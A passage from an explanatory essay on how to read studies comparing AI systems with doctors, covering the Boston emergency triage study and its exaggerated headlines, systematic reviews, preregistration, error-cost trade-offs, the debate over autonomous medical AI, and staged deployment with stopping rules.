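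The AI did best at every stage, but the differences were statistically significant only at the first two. Someone promoting the AI can quote its nine-patient lead over the better physician at triage, while a sceptic can quote its two-patient lead at admission.

The study is too small for sceptics to call the result at admission a tie. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani of the newsletter You Can Know Things, who is training in emergency medicine, writes that there was no difference at admission, and allenlimd calls the two sides equivalent. But with 76 patients, the margin around the AI's 3-point lead over the better physician is about 13 points either way if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the AI could have been clearly better or clearly worse. The study is also too small to show whether the AI's advantage shrank as more information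 arrived.

Both physicians specialised in internal medicine. Brodeur and colleagues state this in a figure caption but do not list it among the study's limitations. Panthagani points out that the physicians fell furthest behind at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle. Emergency doctors might have done better at those stages, but nobody tested them, and two would still have been a very small sample of their profession.

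She also objects to the measure. A doctor in an emergency department mainly wants to know whether something could kill the patient, so a short list for chest pain should include a heart attack even when heartburn is more likely. A doctor who makes that choice may score worse on this test. The more relevant measure is how often doctors and the AI leave out a deadly condition. The paper's closest result covers dangerous diagnoses in the teaching cases, where the AI had no clear lead over physicians.

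### From the paper to the headlines

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, only in internal and emergency medicine, and only on six aspects of clinical reasoning. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often depend less on the exact diagnosis than on how urgently to treat patients and where to send them. They conclude that prospective trials are urgently needed, and that hospitals using such tools should monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy.

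The headlines mentioned few of these limits. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave the result as 67% for the AI and 55% for physicians. It fairly used the better physician's score, but did not mention that these were the triage figures or that the gap was much smaller at admission. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reported that the model had proved it could conduct real-world triage, which means deciding which patients to see first. The AI had only listed possible diagnoses from notes a triage nurse had already written.

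NPR first claimed in a headline that AI had outperformed emergency doctors, then corrected the headline the next day. The copy on local station WRVO's website, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), includes the correction but still has the original mistake in a photo caption. TechCrunch changed its headline too, after Panthagani's criticism.

Journalists exaggerated, and so did the press release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the release "too optimistic" for claiming that the AI outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, though he considered the paper excellent. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the researchers had not analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated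 among older patients or those who speak little English, which the average would not show.

The researchers were more careful in interviews. Arjun Manrai, a senior author, told NPR that none of them thought the findings justified replacing doctors, whatever companies might say. Adam Rodman told Narang that deploying the model would not by itself improve patient care.

### What reviews of the research found

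A systematic review collects all the studies that meet stated criteria, which should stop a reviewer from quoting only the favourable ones, but it cannot recover results that the original researchers left out. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu et al., 2019) found 82 studies of AI for medical images, but only 14 tested the AI on outside data and compared it with professionals on the same sample. In those 14, the AI had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. Even these similar figures were based on only the most accurate result from each study.

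A year later, in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined how well researchers had designed such comparisons and whether their claims fitted the evidence. Of 81 non-randomised studies, only nine were prospective, and six took place in real clinical settings, according to Physician's Weekly. The median number of human experts was four, and 58 studies had a high risk of bias. Fierce Healthcare reported that the abstracts tended to overstate the results. Many people read only the abstract. Nagendran and colleagues asked researchers to temper their conclusions.

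These reviews are old and cover even older models, but the reporting problems have outlasted those models. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of software that tells pancreatic cancer from an inflamed pancreas. The two can look alike on a scan, but cancer may require major surgery. Eight of the studies compared AI with clinicians on the same data.

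| | Sets of results | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32 | 88% (85–91) | 88% (85–90) |
| Clinicians | 14 | 77% (66–85) | 80% (71–87) |

The AI's lead is large, but the studies included no formal paired tests. A paired test compares how often each side was right about a patient the other got wrong. Suppose an AI catches 88 of 100 cancers and clinicians catch 77. If the AI caught all 77 of theirs and 11 more, chance would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 1,000 trials. If it instead caught 23 cancers that the clinicians missed and missed 12 that they caught, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. A hospital would also want to know about those 12 missed cancers before replacing clinicians with the AI.

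The AI had four sets of results per study on average, and the clinicians fewer than two. Lu and colleagues treated all the sets as independent, although several could come from the same patients. This probably makes the intervals too narrow, and a study that tried many algorithms could count several times. Across all 28 studies in the review, the AI's sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 88%. Selecting only the most accurate result from each study raised both by two points, at least as much as the AI's leads in the 2019 review.

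Lu and colleagues concluded in their abstract that AI exceeded the accuracy typical of conventional imaging alone, but they wrote in the body of the paper that AI cannot yet be regarded as superior to clinicians or as a replacement for them. The abstract also gives the number of studies as both 25 and 28.

*Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* reviews 27 studies of software that looks for a swollen optic nerve. Most of the papers fell short of a standard checklist for AI in medical imaging. The introduction was the only section where most of them met more than half of the requirements, and they did worst on the results section.

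### Selection against AI

Critics can choose their evidence just as selectively. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reported that in three retrospective studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. Eric Topol, who co-wrote the review by Nagendran and colleagues, called the findings "very disappointing" and quoted that result on Twitter (Links Medicus, *Systematic review finds there is insufficient evidence that AI breast cancer screening*, 2021).

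That sentence covers three of the review's 12 studies. Quoting them was reasonable because they included 79,910 of the review's 131,822 women, according to Physician's Weekly (2021). But Freeman and colleagues concluded, as Hospital Healthcare also reported, that the evidence was insufficient to judge how accurate AI would be in screening, so a good system could exist.

The result is also out of date. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the field had moved on to randomised evaluation by September 2026, and the MASAI trial had found more cancers with AI support. Anyone who still quotes the 34 of 36 figure as a verdict on current systems is choosing an old study because it suits their argument.

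Striking individual failures are even easier to misuse. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 health conversations and has 10 million such conversations a day, it will produce 100 examples daily. A journalist needs only one for a story, and the user often has a transcript, whereas a doctor's bad advice in a consulting room usually leaves no such record. The examples are still worth publishing because they can reveal a fault that the developer should fix, but they cannot show whether people would be safer without the chatbot.

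To judge that, a reader needs the human error rate on the same task, just as with flaws in AI-written code. Panthagani, who criticizes the emergency headlines carefully, warns in the same article that ChatGPT Health can miss life-threatening conditions, but gives no rate for doctors or for people searching the web. In the study by Bean and colleagues, one of the two replies about bleeding around the brain was plainly dangerous, but chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as people without a chatbot. Reviews of AI errors, such as *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024), can help hospitals decide what to watch for, but ranking AI against radiologists requires both sides' errors on the same mammograms.

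### Registering the plan and reporting everything

Preregistration is the best protection against selective reporting. Before seeing any results, researchers publish a dated plan that names the main comparison, the version of the AI and its threshold, the people it will be compared with, the number of cases and the method of analysis. If the plan names sensitivity at triage and the paper leads with specificity at admission, anyone can see that the main comparison has changed.

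Naming one main comparison brings the chance of a false win back to 5%, however many others the researchers make. Alternatively, they can require stronger evidence for each comparison. With ten comparisons, allowing each a 0.5% chance of a false win keeps the overall chance near 5%. But this stricter rule lowers the chance of detecting a real difference to about 50% in a study that would have had an 80% chance under the usual rule. Researchers can still explore other measures and subgroups, as long as they label those results as exploratory and somebody tests the promising ones on new patients.

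Preregistration works less well for retrospective studies, because the data already exist and the researchers may have looked at them. An outside group can help by keeping the test cases hidden until the developers have finalized their system. A registered plan can still describe a bad comparison, such as one with two physicians from the wrong specialty, but registration makes that choice visible while there is still time to object.

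Researchers should publish every comparison they planned, including those the AI lost, with the counts of true and false positives and negatives for both the AI and the humans. They should also show how often each was right when the other was wrong, which the pancreatic studies needed for a paired test. Several checklists now set minimum standards for reporting. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes two, SPIRIT-AI for the plans of clinical trials and CONSORT-AI for their results, and notes that their acceptance depends on journals adopting them. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

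Journals can't enforce a checklist on company websites, and Meta chose which moderation results to announce on its own site. A buyer has more power, and can ask a vendor for the registered plan and the complete results before signing a contract. A hospital could also run its own version of the Boston test. Before opening any records, it would choose triage as the stage to test, missed deadly conditions as the main measure, and its own emergency doctors as the human comparison. It would also commit in advance to publishing the results, whichever side did better.

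## Comparing whole workflows and the cost of each error

A hospital could run a fair, preregistered test of an AI system against its own emergency doctors and still not learn which workflow to adopt, because the test covers only AI alone and doctors alone. The hospital could also show doctors the AI's suggestions, ask the AI for a second opinion after a doctor has decided, or give the AI the routine cases and the doctors the rest. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that solo tests measure something different from tests of people and AI working together. They would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen and save tests with real participants for systems close to deployment.

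### How the cost of errors changes the ranking

Workflows can also differ in how harmful their mistakes are. Suppose System A makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and System B makes 60. Ten of A's errors are severe, such as sending home a patient with a heart attack, and 30 are minor, such as ordering an unnecessary blood test. B makes 5 severe errors and 55 minor ones. If a minor error counts as one unit of harm and a severe error as *r* units, the expected-loss formula gives these totals per 1,000 cases:

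*System A: 30 + 10r*

*System B: 55 + 5r*

| Harm of a severe error, in minor errors | System A | System B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | A |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| 20 | 230 | 155 | B |
| 100 | 1,030 | 555 | B |

The ranking reverses when a severe error is five times as bad as a minor one. This break-even ratio is the number of extra minor errors divided by the number of severe errors avoided:

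*(55 − 30) ÷ (10 − 5) = 5*

A hospital can use this ratio without deciding exactly how bad a missed heart attack is. It only has to decide whether missing one is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, and almost everyone would agree that it is. The choice is harder in the earlier screening example, where the AI found ten more cancers than the radiologists but raised 1,592 more false alarms, for a break-even ratio of 159. People could reasonably disagree about whether finding one more cancer is worth 159 false alarms.

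Severe errors are usually rare, so their count is the least certain number in the comparison, and it also matters most to the ranking. If A makes 10 severe errors and B makes 5, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 either way. B might avoid 13 severe errors per 1,000 cases, which would lower the break-even ratio to about 2. It might also avoid none, in which case A would be better at any ratio.

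### The argument for AI without doctors

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues challenge the assumption of many doctors and regulators that the safest workflow is a doctor assisted by AI. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor who stays to correct its mistakes will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

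Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes much of their evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, examiners approved of how Google's AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. The essay also cites Microsoft's 2025 test, in which the physicians had no references or colleagues. One study, a 2023 randomised trial, involved real treatment. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. That is an impressive result for a narrow task with a measurable target, but it provides little evidence about diagnosis.

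Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why a doctor supervising an AI might do harm. People often reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and experts do so most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it, as seems to have happened to some endoscopists. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors correcting it could introduce errors of their own.

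The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a doctor reviews every answer and corrects half of the AI's mistakes, but sometimes overrules a right answer.

| AI accuracy | AI errors in 10,000 cases | Errors the doctor fixes | Right answers the doctor can overrule before the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 1 in 1,998 |

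At 99.9% accuracy, hardly any doctor could be careful enough to reduce the number of errors. But the table counts every error equally, and a doctor who adds more errors than they fix can still make patients safer if the errors they fix are harmful enough. If each mistake the doctor fixes is 100 times as harmful as each one they add, the doctor could wrongly overrule one right answer in 20 before total harm began to rise.

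Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company run by his son and co-author Neal Khosla. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that the essay's central claim is plausible anyway. That is fair, but these interests are still a reason to check how the four chose their evidence. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on a trial of GPT-4, which is also old. They make an exception for radiology, where they accept that people and AI work best together.

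### Replies from doctors

John Whyte of the American Medical Association rejected the essay's premise. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The association's new framework makes physicians responsible for weighing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. This describes doctors' work well, but it isn't evidence that their involvement reduces harm. A patient with chest pain might well prefer the AI if it missed fewer heart attacks.

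Whyte's other objection, that some of the studies were simulations, is stronger. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, also reports that the association and five other medical societies said in a joint statement that portraying AI as inherently better informed than doctors could undermine patients' trust. The statement came a day after the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised AI second opinions in those terms.

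The association has interests of its own. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Liability can also affect how well doctors supervise AI. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that a doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation has violated the standard of care if the patient is harmed. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to overrule the AI even when it is right.

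According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment. A hospital could hold a doctor accountable for an AI service without asking that doctor to approve every decision, so accountability does not determine how many cases a doctor should check.

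Sumant Ranji gave the most useful reply, in comments published by UCSF CODEX. Researchers who study the quality of health care distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Decades of work show that improving a process does not always improve the outcome, and most of the essay's evidence concerns processes. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, where better recorded decisions did not reduce treatment failure. The trial shows why higher scores for diagnosis are not enough, though it does not refute the case for AI working alone, because it tested an AI assistant for clinicians.

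Emanuel conceded to Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinics and that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Without that figure, nobody can say how accurate an AI must be to replace doctors.

Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book about AI in medicine, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors "given a curated set of facts". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that the advantage extends to real patients, in a response published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They cite the 461 urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, where the AI questioned patients itself and experts rated its recommendations above those of physicians who had access to the AI's. This is better evidence than a written case, but the experts didn't assess how patients fared, and some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

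They also object that participants in Bean and colleagues' study described invented patients' symptoms instead of their own. One participant described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which a real sufferer might not have done. The criticism is reasonable, but it does not justify their claim that the study proves only that laypeople should not act as intermediaries between patients and AI. AMIE was also tested on simulated patients, played by trained actors who are probably better than most patients at describing symptoms.

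### Experiments on people and AI together

Emanuel and colleagues base their claim about supervising doctors mainly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that it could average results from different tasks. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In October 2026, the same researchers published a sequel on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents did most of the reviewing.

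| Performance of people and AI together | 2024 (95% interval) | 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

A vendor could quote the top row to show that AI helps people, and a critic of human oversight could quote the bottom one. Both would be right, because the rows use different baselines. The bottom row makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, because it compares them with the better of two scores, which in a small experiment is partly due to luck.

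The 2024 result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team saw both effects with the same experimental design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

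In more than 95% of the reviewed systems, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The follow-up found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it can't show that the division was the cause. A workflow of this kind succeeded in the MASAI breast screening trial, where AI scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

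Recent trials of AI-aided diagnosis also show doctors gaining less from AI than one would expect from its solo scores. In the GPT-4 trial on six written cases, access to the model barely raised physicians' scores, although the model alone did far better. The newer ALLIANCE trial, which Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises, gave 82 physicians difficult rheumatology cases. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among those who consulted a certified AI tool, and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who used ordinary search tools. But the AI group took 94 seconds per case and the other group took 206. Yesil Science warns of faster "confident mistakes". That is too gloomy, because similar accuracy in less than half the time would benefit a busy clinic.

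The evidence suggests that if AI alone is clearly more accurate, a person who sees its full answer and makes the final decision will probably lower average accuracy. It does not establish that AI alone is more accurate in most real clinical work, that it would beat a better-designed combination, or how human involvement affects rare, severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues write that people may be worth keeping in the process to prevent such errors, even when AI is more accurate on average.

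A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning real patients to AI alone, doctors alone or a combination, and counting serious harm in each group. Most existing research cannot settle these questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported results for AI alone. The other 31 could show that AI helped doctors, but not whether adding a doctor improved on the AI's own results.

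### When two readers make the same mistake

A second reader helps only with mistakes that the other reader doesn't share:

*share missed by both = share missed by one × share of those that the other also misses*

If two readers each miss 10% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of cancers will get past both. If one reader misses 60% of the cancers that the other missed, 6% will. If both readers are copies of the same model and give the same answers, 10% will, and the second reading catches nothing new.

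Doctors and AI share some mistakes, but not all. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians could diagnose about a third of the cases that a model had missed. This makes a physician a useful second reader, provided they form an independent opinion.

Seeing the AI's answer first can destroy that independence. Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases with access to AI suggestions. Physicians who received only accurate suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. If the whole loss came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each. In an American study from 2023, systematically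 biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 points. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should test them on cases where the AI is wrong.

If every hospital uses the same model, they all make the same mistakes. When radiologists at 100 hospitals each misread 2% of scans, they will often misread different ones, so a patient who seeks a second opinion has a good chance of a correct reading. If all 100 hospitals use one model that also misreads 2%, the patient will probably get the same wrong answer, so an error is less likely to be corrected even though the error rate is the same. A faulty update could also affect every hospital on the same day. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which isn't possible with radiologists.

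Content moderation has a similar problem. If a model mistakes a harmless phrase for a threat, it may remove every post that contains the phrase, and an appeal to the same model will usually fail. Using another company's model to review appeals may help, but Vaccaro and colleagues, who used Claude to audit GPT models' work in their follow-up study, warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

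### What a clean record can rule out

Severe harm may be so rare that a study never sees it. If the true chance of harm is *p* per case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which for all but very small studies is close to:

*upper 95% bound = 3 ÷ n*

| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate |
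|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A run of 500 cases without a serious injury rules out only injury rates above 0.6%. At that rate, a service with a million patients a year would seriously injure 6,000 of them. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases of Utah's prescription pilot were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one patient in 400.

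Even a safe system can easily have an incident. If it seriously harms one patient in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without causing serious harm. After a single incident, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and researchers would need about 47,000 cases to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000.

For the rule to hold, somebody must also notice the harm when it occurs. If a hospital detects only half of all serious injuries, it needs twice as many cases without a detected injury to establish the same upper limit on the injury rate. The cases must also resemble future ones, and they won't if the pilot excluded the sickest patients or the developer has since replaced the model.

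### Non-inferiority margins

An AI system that is cheaper or faster than people may be worth using even if it is no more accurate. To test this, researchers set a non-inferiority margin before they see any results. The margin is the largest loss of performance they would accept in return for the other benefits. The system passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in performance stays within the margin.

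Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of patients and the AI misdiagnoses 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The AI passes if the test allows it to be up to two points worse than doctors, but fails if the margin is one point. If doctors and the AI both really have a 5% error rate, a study needs about 1,900 cases for each to give the AI an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin, and about 7,500 for each with a one-point margin.

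Severe errors need their own margin. If doctors make a fatal mistake in 0.1% of cases, a margin of one percentage point would allow the AI to make eleven times as many. Researchers should also keep comparing new versions with the original human service. If each version only has to come within one point of the last, the fifth could be almost five points worse than the original doctors.

### The cost of waiting

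Demanding more evidence also leaves patients exposed to the existing service's errors in the meantime. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that American doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. This estimate indicates how much harm a better service might prevent, but it doesn't measure how much of that harm AI would prevent.

Delaying an AI system does the most harm where there is no existing service for it to replace. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in a remote district have an eye disease that will blind them without treatment, and nobody screens for it. An AI system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find 40 of them and wrongly refer 95 healthy people. The break-even ratio is about 2.4 unnecessary referrals per case found (95 ÷ 40), which most people would accept. In a city where specialists already find 45 of the 50, the same system would miss five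 more people. A regulator could reasonably approve it in the district and reject it in the city, as long as the district has somewhere to send the patients the system finds.

Uncertainty about the AI makes the choice harder. Suppose a group of clinics sees 1,000 patients a month and seriously harms 60 of them through mistakes. Experts think there is an 80% chance that an AI workflow would reduce the number harmed to 40, and a 20% chance that it would raise it to 90. The clinics could wait a year, switch all patients at once, or try the AI on a tenth of them for three months.

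A three-month pilot would cover 300 patients. The clinics would expect 12 serious harms if the AI is better and 27 if it is worse, so they agree in advance to stop if the count reaches 20. This rule gives them about a 2% chance of stopping a better system and a 6% chance of expanding a worse one.

| Plan | Change in serious harms over a year if the AI is better | If the AI is worse | Average, weighted by probability |
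|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch everyone at once | 240 fewer | 360 more | 120 fewer |
| Pilot, then expand or stop | 182 fewer | 25 more | 141 fewer |

Waiting avoids the risk of a bad system but gives up the likely benefit. The pilot keeps most of that benefit and removes over 90% of the possible harm. If the experts were more than about 85% sure the AI was better, switching at once would prevent more harm on average, which is a reason to move faster where the existing service is very poor. The calculation also assumes the clinics learn of each harm within the three months, but they might not learn of a missed cancer for years.

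### Staged deployment with stopping rules

A pilot of 300 patients can detect a large change in common harms but reveals almost nothing about rare ones, so the clinics need to expand in stages. They might begin with a silent trial, then let the AI act only with a doctor's approval. After that, it could act alone on 300 low-risk patients, then 3,000, then 30,000. If no patient is seriously harmed, the 3 ÷ *n* rule puts the highest plausible rate of serious harm at 1 in 100 after the first of these last three stages, 1 in 1,000 after the second, and 1 in 10,000 after the third. Each limit is established before many more people are exposed.

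Stopping rules are most useful when the clinics write them before the first patient arrives. The rules should state which harms count, how many will trigger a pause, who looks for them, and who can stop the system. The clinics also need to check random cases that seemed to go well, because complaints alone will miss many errors. They should set the review dates in advance too. If they check every week and expand the first time the numbers look good, they are more likely to act on a lucky result. A death that the AI probably caused should still lead to an immediate review.

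It also matters what happens when a regulator makes no decision. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has drafted a model state law that would license companies to provide medical care through AI, including without human supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a new system would get a two-year provisional licence and graduate once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This resembles staged deployment, but if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, it would have to issue the provisional licence automatically, based on the company's sworn word. An overworked agency could then let a system begin treating patients without examining its results.
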